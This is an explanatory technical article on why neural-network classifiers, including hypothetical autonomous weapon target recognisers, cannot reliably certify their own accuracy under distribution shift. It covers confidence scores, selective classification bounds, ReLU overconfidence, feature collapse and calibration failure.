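# Why machine learning systems cannot reliably certify their own competence under distribution shift

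## What it means for a system to certify its own competence

A machine learning system learns a task from examples, and it can do well on data resembling those examples but badly on data that differ from them. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. Most systems also attach a number to each answer, meant to express how likely the answer is to be right. That number, or a more elaborate check built on it, may not reliably settle whether the system should be allowed to act without a person reviewing its output. The check draws on the same model and training data as the answer, so a shift that makes the answer less reliable may do the same to the check.

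### The 2021 Air Force test

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target recognition program that was usually wrong and overestimated its own accuracy. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for multiple missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Simpson was more worried that "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

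The article does not give the number of test images, describe the model or explain how the confidence was measured, and no technical report appears to have followed. *Confident AI* (2022), a research paper motivated by the test, cites the news article for both figures.

These gaps leave both figures ambiguous. The 90% might be the average of the scores that the program gave its detections, or a success rate carried over from the earlier data. The 25% might be the share of missiles that the program found, or the share of its detections that really were missiles. In a weapon, missed missiles would leave targets standing, while false detections would lead to strikes on things that are not targets. It is also impossible to say how much of the drop came from the angle, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed too. Retellings have added errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI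 Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the missile to a surface-to-air one and called the 90% a "confidence interval", which is a different statistical idea. In 2026 Air Force Times placed the 25% "in real conditions", a detail absent from the original report.

The test is therefore more an illustration than a measurement. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) provides better public evidence for the effect of angle alone. Shaya trained neural networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types and varied the depression angle, which is the radar's angle below the horizontal, while holding the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at one angle correctly identified 83 to 89% of vehicles at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, to 39% at 30° and to 26% at 45°, where blind guessing would give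 2.5%. Shaya measured accuracy but not confidence, so the experiment supports only half of Simpson's story. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the images, reports no good method for handling such changes in angle or changes in scene.

### A recogniser, a self-check and a gate

A target recognition program usually has a classifier at its core. The classifier takes an input, such as an image, and scores every answer on a fixed list ("tank", "truck", "missile launcher"). In most neural networks, the last step forces the scores to be positive and add up to 1. The classifier outputs the answer with the highest score, and that score is the confidence.

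A confidence of 0.95 does not necessarily mean a 95% chance of being right. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons. Training rewards correct answers more than accurate probabilities, and the list of possible answers has no entry for "none of the above". In their example, a program that reads handwritten zip codes must divide a total score of 1 among the ten digits even when it is given a page with a squashed bug on it.

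Now suppose that a weapon fires on the classifier's answer whenever the confidence score reaches a threshold, say 0.9, and otherwise holds. This design has three parts: a target recogniser, a self-check that uses the system's own model, training data and current input to assess whether the recogniser's answer is reliable, and a gate that fires or holds depending on the result. Here the self-check is simply the confidence score. A more elaborate weapon might compare several models, or measure how far the image lies from the training images. In every version, no person or outside instrument confirms the self-check's result before the weapon fires. Self-certification means treating the result of a self-check as sufficient justification to act.

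No known weapon works exactly like this. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that systems which operate without direct human control typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. But in 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme, since completed, to build learning systems that continuously assess their own performance as weather, lighting and other conditions change. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) describes giving that assessment to a human teammate, who "can make a more informed choice". In the gated weapon, the assessment controls firing directly, without a human teammate.

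The design has a standard mathematical form, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, worked out for neural networks. Let $f$ be the classifier, $\kappa(x)$ the confidence for input $x$, and $\theta$ the threshold. The gate is a function $g$ with

$$g(x) = 1 \text{ if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta, \qquad g(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Where $g(x)=1$ the system gives the answer $f(x)$, and where $g(x)=0$ the output is "don't know". The quantity of interest is the error rate among the cases that pass the gate, which for the weapon means the share of shots at wrong targets. Call it $R$. Geifman and El-Yaniv look for a gate such that

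$$\Pr\{R > r^*\} < \delta,$$

where $r^*$ is the highest error rate the user will accept and $\delta$ is the probability that the test data were unrepresentative enough to mislead.

For a threshold fixed in advance, the bound comes from counting. Engineers run the system on labelled test images, of which $n$ pass the gate and $k$ of those turn out wrong. The bound $b$ is the error rate at which so few mistakes would turn up with probability only $\delta$:

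$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

If there are no mistakes, this simplifies to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a target of 2%, $n$ is 342. After that many accepted images without an error, the engineers may state that the true error rate is at most 2%, using a method that fails less than once in a thousand times. Geifman and El-Yaniv also search for a good threshold, which loosens the bound slightly because each threshold tried is another chance for the bound to fail. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they asked for at most 1% error. The resulting gate accepted 78.6% of fresh test images, and the classifier erred on 0.92% of those.

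None of this requires the confidence scores to be true probabilities. Poor scores may make the gate hold too often or the bound looser than the user wanted, but the bound stays valid. The proof does require that the labelled test images and the images met in use come independently from the same distribution. If the 342 images show missiles from the side and the weapon then flies overhead, the 2% figure applies only to missiles seen from the side.

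### How conditions can change

The training data pair each input $x$ with its correct answer $y$ and follow some joint distribution $p(x,y)$. A shift occurs when the data the system encounters in use follow a different distribution. Researchers classify shifts by which part of $p$ changes.

Distribution shift is often covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes but their relation to the answers, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. In military use, a new sensor angle can cause it, and so can snow, which changes most of a launcher's pixels but not what the object is. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the American targeting platform, identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy was below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. An enemy can also cause the shift deliberately.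 Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) describes Russian supply trucks with high-contrast patterns that, in the view of the engineer Todd Humphreys, push them outside what the drones' classifiers saw in training. Developers can retrain the classifiers on the stripes, but the enemy can then change the pattern.

Class frequencies can also change. In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes while the appearance of each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that large groups of Russian armoured vehicles had become rare along the front by January 2026. A Ukrainian National Guard spokesman, quoted in Odessa Journal, described Russian forces turning to infantry groups and light vehicles such as buggies and motorcycles. Suppose a classifier learned when tanks were common, and a tank is nine times as likely as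 a truck to produce a particular blurred image. If half the vehicles are tanks, as in training, the correct probability of "tank" is 90%, and the weapon with its threshold at 0.9 fires. If only one vehicle in ten is now a tank, the correct probability for the same image is 50%, but the classifier still gives it a score of 0.9.

Concept shift, a change in $p(y \mid x)$, is a harder case for any self-check. Both sides in Ukraine field equipment of the same type or design lineage, which Janes notes is difficult to tell apart at the ranges where modern weapons engage. They also capture it from each other. Forces News, for example, reports on a Russian T-72B3M tank that Ukraine's Azov Brigade recovered from a minefield. Such a capture causes concept shift only if the label depends on who holds the tank. A classifier that outputs "T-72" remains correct, but one that outputs "enemy tank" is wrong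 from the day the tank changes hands. The image may still match the training data perfectly, in which case a self-check that tests for unfamiliar images cannot detect the error.

Finally, some classes never appear in the training data. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is so scared of Ukrainian drones* describes tanks that have lost their turrets and become heavy infantry carriers. If a classifier has no class for such vehicles, every answer it can give is wrong. One of Shaya's experiments comes close to this situation. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had training images at two radar angles, and the other ten had them at only one. When tested on those ten types at the missing angle, 45° away, the networks recognised them 9% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the other thirty types. Accuracy on the thirty was 68.6%, so the system would have seemed to work to a user at that angle.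 Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but the results show only which class the networks chose.

The boundaries between these kinds of shift are not sharp. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats new classes as label shift and lists a changed camera angle as a cause of what it calls semantic shift, not covariate shift. Real shifts also combine several kinds. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes pure covariate shift and pure label shift as the most popular assumptions in the field, partly because they are easy to compute with, and reports the criticism that neither is enough for common tasks. The classification still matters because a method that corrects for one kind of shift generally relies on the others being absent. For instance, the correction for tanks becoming rarer assumes that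 their appearance has not changed.

### Flagging, estimating and certifying

People who say a machine should know its limits may be asking for any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The most modest form of self-certification is to flag a suspicious input. A detector marks an input as unlike the training data, and the system can then call a human or fall back on some safe behaviour. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to specify such a detector by two numbers: the share of unfamiliar inputs it should catch and the share of ordinary ones it may wrongly mark. Neither number is the error rate on unmarked inputs. Even so, a detector that catches half of the unfamiliar inputs is worth having if the alternative is to catch none.

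An estimate gives a value for the error rate itself, usually over a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. In Simpson's test, a good estimate would have been near 75%. Without a margin of error, though, an estimate can be off by any amount, and nobody using the system in the field has the true labels needed to check it.

To certify a system's competence is to state that its error rate is below a fixed bound, with a fixed probability that the statement is wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee has this form, as does the one in *Learn then Test* (2021), which sets an error level of 15% and a failure probability of 10% for a photograph classifier that may abstain. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to cover the error rate, the probability of acceptance and the usefulness of the system together.

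*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what a certificate requires beyond an estimate. The method first estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, using signals such as the model's confidence. It then uses a statistical test to compare the average estimates on the old and new data. It outputs "suitable" only if accuracy on the new data has probably not fallen by more than a chosen margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On satellite images from other years and regions, it detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points. But the verdict is reliable only if the per-answer estimates are right on average in both the old and new conditions. Pouget and colleagues write that this is impossible to achieve without specific assumptions about how the two differ.

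A weapon that fires without human approval needs a certificate of its own competence. The absence of a warning is no evidence of a low error rate, and an estimate of unknown quality cannot show that fewer than 2% of targets are wrong. The weapon relies on a threshold and an error bound that engineers derived elsewhere from labeled images, but it has no labels when it fires. To certify itself, it would have to establish from its model, its training data and the current input that the bound still holds under current conditions. Rudner and Toner support uncertainty methods as an added layer of safety, but hold that nobody can verify in advance that a system will accurately estimate its chance of being correct in novel, untested conditions. The question is whether any self-check can establish that the bound still holds, and what assumptions about the shift that would require.

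## Why neural networks can be confident and wrong

The simplest self-check is the confidence score. It would work under distribution shift if confidence fell whenever an input was unlike the training data, but nothing guarantees this in most neural networks. Confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data, and it can stay high for a new kind of object that resembles a known one. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the other.

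### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for each class in the training data. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on input $x$, and $K$ for the number of classes. A function called softmax turns the scores into confidence by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5 for "tank" and 3 for "truck" give 88% confidence in "tank", and so do scores of −95 and −97. If very low scores meant that the image resembled neither vehicle, softmax would discard that information.

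Softmax compares only known classes, so the zip code reader described earlier has to divide its confidence among ten digits even when the page shows a squashed bug. An even split, with 50% for each of two classes or 10% for each of ten, can indicate doubt. But ordinary training rewards right answers on the training examples and doesn't require an even split on other inputs. Even when a split does occur, it doesn't establish that the input is unfamiliar, because a blurred image halfway between a tank and a truck should produce one too.

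*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) tested a threshold on softmax confidence, like the gate described earlier. The threshold helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which are unrecognisable to people but which networks classify with high confidence.

### Far from the training data

A very common type of neural network uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of such a network tends to 100% as an input moves outward in almost any direction.

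The proof starts from the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network reduces to $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a matrix with one row $v_k$ for each class and $a$ is a list of constants. A finite network has finitely many such patterns, which divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

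Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves along a straight line away from the origin. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions. The line must therefore enter some region that it never leaves. From then on, the lead of the top class $k^*$ over any other class $l$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_l).$$

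The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the second stays fixed. The top class's lead over every other class therefore grows without limit, and its softmax confidence tends to 1.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear up to the softmax. This covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling.
- No two classes may have identical rows in $V$, since they could then stay level forever. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.
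- The direction must not be one of the rare ones in which two classes tie for the lead.
- The inputs must be able to grow without limit.

Suppose a classifier takes a single number $x$ and gives "tank" a score of $x$ and "truck" a score of 0. Its confidence in "tank" is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. If all the training data lie between −2 and 2, confidence is 88% at $x = 2$, the edge of the data. At $x = 10$, it is 99.995%, although no training example is nearby. Confidence keeps rising because the score measures distance from the boundary between the two classes and doesn't account for distance from the training data.

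Engineers often reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing by 5 lowers the confidence at $x = 10$ to 88%, but the confidence at $x = 50$ is then 99.995%. Hein and colleagues point out that neither temperature scaling nor rejecting low-confidence predictions will catch inputs far from the training data.

Images do not meet the last condition, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1, which pushed most images outside the valid range of brightness. When the researchers forced the values back into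 that range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the noise images.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, object that magnifying an input is a poor model of unfamiliarity, because it is doubtful that a handwritten digit with brighter pixels is unfamiliar. However, some inputs, such as time, have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to networks in which only some inputs grow. The proof absorbs the fixed inputs into the constants of the first layer, which leaves a smaller ReLU network that meets the original conditions. There, the inputs are a brain scan and a time, and predictions reach their limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the observed data. A target recogniser that took range or elapsed time as an input alongside the image could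 have the same problem.

The theorem does not apply to some networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024) that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network for each input, keeps the scores bounded, so confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 100%. This guarantee is weak because a lead of only 10 in the scores already gives 99.995% confidence.

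### Close to the training data

A network can also be overconfident, for a different reason, on valid images that are not extremely far from its training data, such as ones with snow, a new camera angle or a tank without its turret. A deep network converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the softmax layer computes confidence from these alone. Training preserves information that helps separate the training classes but need not preserve the rest. If the lost information distinguishes a new object from a known one, the network gives both objects the same features and therefore the same confidence. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse.

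In their example, each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label depends on whether $x_1$ is positive, apart from occasional errors, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$. It therefore treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), even though 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. Whether this is a fault depends on what $x_2$ measures, so the training data cannot settle it. The classifier should flag such an extreme value if $x_2$ is a medical reading, but is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet.

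Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, showed feature collapse in a small network that separates two clusters of points on a plane. Training squeezed the plane almost into a line, and a point from an unrelated area landed on top of one of the clusters. When the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a self-check that uses only those features cannot tell the inputs apart, and *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes detection as impossible in principle. In a similar toy example, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) finds that test accuracy alone cannot reveal the collapse.

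More recent theory explains why narrow training data make this worse. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, study networks whose training images all come from one domain, such as a single type of medical scan. They divide the input into class features $x_y$, which determine the label in training, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the type of image and are statistically independent of $x_y$. They then model training as a search for the representation $z$ that minimises

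$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. The ideal $z$ retains as little as possible about the input while still predicting the label $y$. The theorem is that this representation has $I(x_d;z)=0$, so it contains no trace of the domain. If every training image is an X-ray, the fact that an image is an X-ray does not help with diagnosis, and optimal compression removes it.

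Real networks compress less than this, and Yang and colleagues did not measure the mutual information directly, but their experiments suggest the same conclusion. They trained a network on images of colon tissue and tested how well its confidence separated those images from images of other domains. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the colon images also accepted 53% of the others, including 38% of the handwritten digits. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) also reports that training on a single domain causes a particularly severe loss of dimensions in the features.

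A target recogniser trained on images from one sensor would be a single-domain system in this sense. Nothing in its training would lead it to preserve the characteristics that all its images share, even though those characteristics would reveal a change of sensor like the one in Simpson's test.

Some useful information may survive until the final layer. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that small weights in that layer suppress features that could separate known classes from unknown ones. Its method uses the features both before and after this weighting, and it significantly outperformed earlier methods on several network designs. It cannot recover information that earlier layers have lost.

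Softmax confidence can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues explain that a deep network filters its input for the patterns that distinguish its classes. An unrelated image seldom contains those patterns in the usual combinations, so it tends to produce weaker features and lower confidence. When they fed about 100 million random patterns to a digit classifier, the inputs it classified most confidently had visible traces of digits.

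Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much each mechanism contributes to failure. They used AUROC, the probability that an uncertainty measure rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as less certain than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect measure scores 100%. Softmax averaged 88.4% across five standard image sets. They attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall to softmax giving high confidence to unusual features, and 7.4 points to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features. The split is approximate because they counted as overlap everything that their statistical model of the features failed to separate. It still suggests that, on ordinary images, lost features lower AUROC more than the growth of confidence described by the ReLU theorem does.

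It is less clear whether broader training solves the problem. In the same study, networks first trained on a large and varied image collection had almost no overlap. But Yang and colleagues started from such networks too, and after further training on a single domain, their confidence check missed about 40% of foreign images on average. They think the further training erased the domain features. The two studies used different networks and test images, so they do not directly contradict each other, but starting with broad training does not guarantee that the features survive. Miani (2026) similarly writes in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that larger models and datasets make confidence less miscalibrated but do not remove the structural cause.

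### Which region each remedy covers

One remedy is to train the network to have low confidence away from the data. Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch noise images and penalised confidence on them. A stronger version also searches near each noise image for a similar one with higher confidence and penalises that. In the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and accuracy did not suffer. Confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. But confidence on images from CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of photographs in a hundred other classes, stayed at 76.4%. The ReLU theorem also still holds, because the network's structure is unchanged. A large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

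Another option is to add a class for "none of these" and train it on a miscellaneous collection of images. In a ReLU network the score of an ordinary extra class is also piecewise linear, so a known class can still overtake it far from the data. Rashid and colleagues therefore gave the extra class the score

$$f_{K+1}(x) = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b,$$

where $G(x)$ is the list of features, each of them squared, and all the weights in $w$ are positive. The squares eventually outgrow the other scores. Rashid and colleagues proved that confidence in a known class can then no longer tend to 100%. In ReLU networks, under a condition like the one on identical rows, the extra class wins far enough out along almost any line.

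Adding a third class with a score of $0.2x^2 - 5$ to the earlier example, where the scores were $x$ and 0, lowers confidence in "tank" at $x=10$ from 99.995% to 0.7%. At $x=5$, confidence is still 98.7%, although the training data end at $x=2$. The third class has the highest score only beyond about $x=8$, and the theorem does not limit how far from the training data that point can be.

Rashid and colleagues compared several methods on distant and nearby inputs. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. The distant inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000. Results for these inputs were the same whether the network was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

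| Method | Distant noise | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Low-confidence training on outside images | 100% | 33.4% | 80.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 26.5% | 79.4% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 27.3% | 80.5% |
| Density of features | 0% | 71.0% | 92.8% |

Squaring the features completely solves the problem of overconfidence far from the training data. Nearer the data, it does no better than adding an ordinary extra class, so the improvement there must come from the 300,000 outside images used in training rather than from the theorem. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, none of these methods beat the standard network. The outside images also have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system later encounters, and a weapon's developers can include only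 the vehicles and disguises they have thought of.

The last row of the table uses a method from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which estimates how dense the training data are around an input in feature space. The method rejected all the distant noise but did worst on nearby images. But Rashid and colleagues applied it to their standard network, without the constraint on features that the original paper recommends to prevent collapse.

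That constraint defines distance-aware networks. If $h(x)$ is the network's internal representation and $d$ measures the distance between inputs, then every pair of inputs must satisfy

$$L_1\, d(x_1,x_2) \le \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \le L_2\, d(x_1,x_2),$$

with $0 < L_1 < L_2$. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which presents a method called SNGP, the lower bound stops different inputs from collapsing together, while the upper bound stops meaningless pixel noise from changing the features too much. The network then needs an output layer whose confidence falls with distance from the training features. Hein and colleagues had already proved that classifiers whose scores fade with distance from the training points give nearly equal confidence to every class far away.

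Distance awareness is meant to prevent feature collapse, and it can help a great deal. In the 2021 study by van Amersfoort and colleagues, one method separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers no better than chance without the constraint (an AUROC of 49.8%), but reached 95.9% with it. The two versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

The main difficulty is choosing which distance to preserve, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this is hard for complex data. Common versions preserve the distance between pixel values, but moving a camera slightly can change almost every pixel in an image, while removing a tank's turret changes relatively few. Such a network may therefore treat the camera movement as the greater change. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also warned in 2020 that requiring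 a network to represent irrelevant differences can make accurate classification harder.

The practical methods also do not fully enforce the condition. The 2020 method penalises networks that respond too little or too much to small changes in the input, but van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible and call their explanation of the method's success speculative. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that this method initially failed to produce a reasonable classifier on CIFAR-100 and the larger ImageNet dataset, and needed careful tuning. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) finds that distance constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation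 on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that the small upper bounds in common use pack features closer together, which increases collapse.

The output layer can fail as well. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed in 2021 that SNGP was suitably uncertain in a gap between training points when trained on 1,000 points, but when trained on a million, it was as certain in the still-empty gap as on the data. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, repeats the caution that the reliability of such methods depends on the network's design and training.

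Yang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate filter, which uses a general-purpose image network, with no further training on the task, to measure how far a new image lies from the training images. The filter alone missed 0.9% of images from foreign domains, averaged over ten datasets, but it missed 79.7% of new classes within the same domain. Adding a second check on the classifier's own features changed these rates to 2.5% and 64.3%. On a collection of rock photographs, the combination still missed 52.5% of foreign images, because outliers in the training data, such as a picture of a marble countertop, had made the filter too permissive. A new type of vehicle seen through a weapon's usual sensor would be a new class within the same domain, which is where both versions perform worst.

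## Calibration and how it fails when conditions change

Engineers usually want a model's confidence scores to be calibrated, which means right on average rather than conclusive in every case. Of the answers given with 90% confidence, for example, 90% should be correct. Engineers can achieve this fairly easily for conditions like those in training. But calibration depends on both the model and the data distribution, so a model can lose it when the distribution changes, even if every input is of a familiar kind.

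### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for a classifier's answer, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the correct answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call the classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability is taken over the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, $p(x,y)$. The left-hand side has no value without a distribution, so "this model is calibrated" is incomplete unless the distribution is specified.

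No finite set of test images can confirm the equation exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few answers share the same one. Researchers therefore sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

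$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An invented classifier with 1,000 answers shows the calculation:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
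| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 96% | 86% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.5 percentage points. It doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so some studies also report average confidence minus average accuracy. This difference is 8.5 points here, because the classifier is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two.

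A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a classifier useful. If half of all vehicles are tanks, a program that answers "tank, 50%" to every image has an ECE of zero, but a gate cannot use its scores to separate right answers from wrong ones because every score is the same.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were often badly overconfident. Calibration errors were typically between 4 and 10 percentage points, and a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 reached 16.5. They suggested that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident in those answers, and a large network has more capacity to do so.

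Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant, $T$. Engineers choose the value of $T$ that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall on labelled examples the network didn't train on. At $T = 2$, the earlier scores of 5 for "tank" and 3 for "truck" give 73% confidence instead of 88%. With only this one parameter, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3, and did better on most of the image tasks than methods with many more parameters.

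Temperature scaling cannot change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. With only two classes, it also cannot change how images rank by confidence. A 90% confidence threshold after scaling with $T = 2$ then accepts exactly the images that a 98.8% threshold would have accepted before. Scaling brings the stated confidence closer to the actual accuracy, but adds no information about which answers are wrong.

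Guo and colleagues also state that the method requires the examples used to choose $T$ to come from the same distribution as later inputs.

### The same evidence with fewer tanks

The earlier blurred image, which a tank was nine times as likely as a truck to produce, shows how much depends on this condition. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the vehicle is a tank are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{tank} \mid \text{image})}{\Pr(\text{truck} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{image} \mid \text{tank})}{\Pr(\text{image} \mid \text{truck})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{tank})}{\Pr(\text{truck})}.$$

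If half the vehicles are tanks, the odds of a tank are 9 × 1 = 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, so the answer "tank, 90%" is calibrated. If 1% of the vehicles are tanks, the odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of 1/12, about 8.3%. The network still answers "tank, 90%" because the sensor evidence is the same in both places.

The overall calibration error may not reveal this. Suppose the classifier gives every answer with 90% confidence and correctly labels 90% of tanks and 90% of trucks. Given 100 tanks and 9,900 trucks, it answers "tank" for 90 of the tanks and 990 of the trucks. Only 90 of its 1,080 "tank" answers are right, which is again 8.3%. Yet it labels 9,000 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, which matches its 90% confidence, so its ECE is zero. ECE pools all answers with the same confidence, so the many correct "truck" answers hide the failure. If a weapon fires only at tanks,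 its classifier needs to be calibrated on the "tank" answers alone.

Someone who knows the new frequency can correct the scores by multiplying the odds by 1/99. For 90% confidence that an image shows a tank, the gate's threshold would then have to be 99.9% on the old scale. But a single image doesn't show how common tanks are in the area, so the frequency has to come from another source, such as a reconnaissance report, or be estimated from a batch of new images by assuming that tanks and trucks still look as they did.

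Calibration can also fail while the class frequencies stay the same. Suppose that four in five of the images scored at 90% confidence show a vehicle from the side, and the classifier is always right about those. The rest show a vehicle from above, and it is right about half of them. The score is calibrated because the classifier is right about 90% of these images overall. If the weapon then flies only overhead, the classifier will be right about only half of the images it scores at 90%. This is pure covariate shift, and it causes the failure even though the training data included overhead images, because the score was calibrated only for the original mixture of views.

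As Rudner and Toner write, engineers can manage a particular shift fairly easily if they can foresee it, but in most cases they cannot.

### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how large the failure is in practice. Theirs was the first large comparison of methods under increasing shift, and later studies still build on it. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also rotated handwritten digits, tested a text classifier on newsgroup topics absent from its training data, and replaced a growing share of the entries in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements with random values.

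The study compared an ordinary network, used as the baseline, with temperature scaling and with a deep ensemble, which averaged the outputs of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. It also tested dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of one network and averages the resulting predictions. The remaining methods learned a range of plausible values for the network's weights, either in every layer or only in the last.

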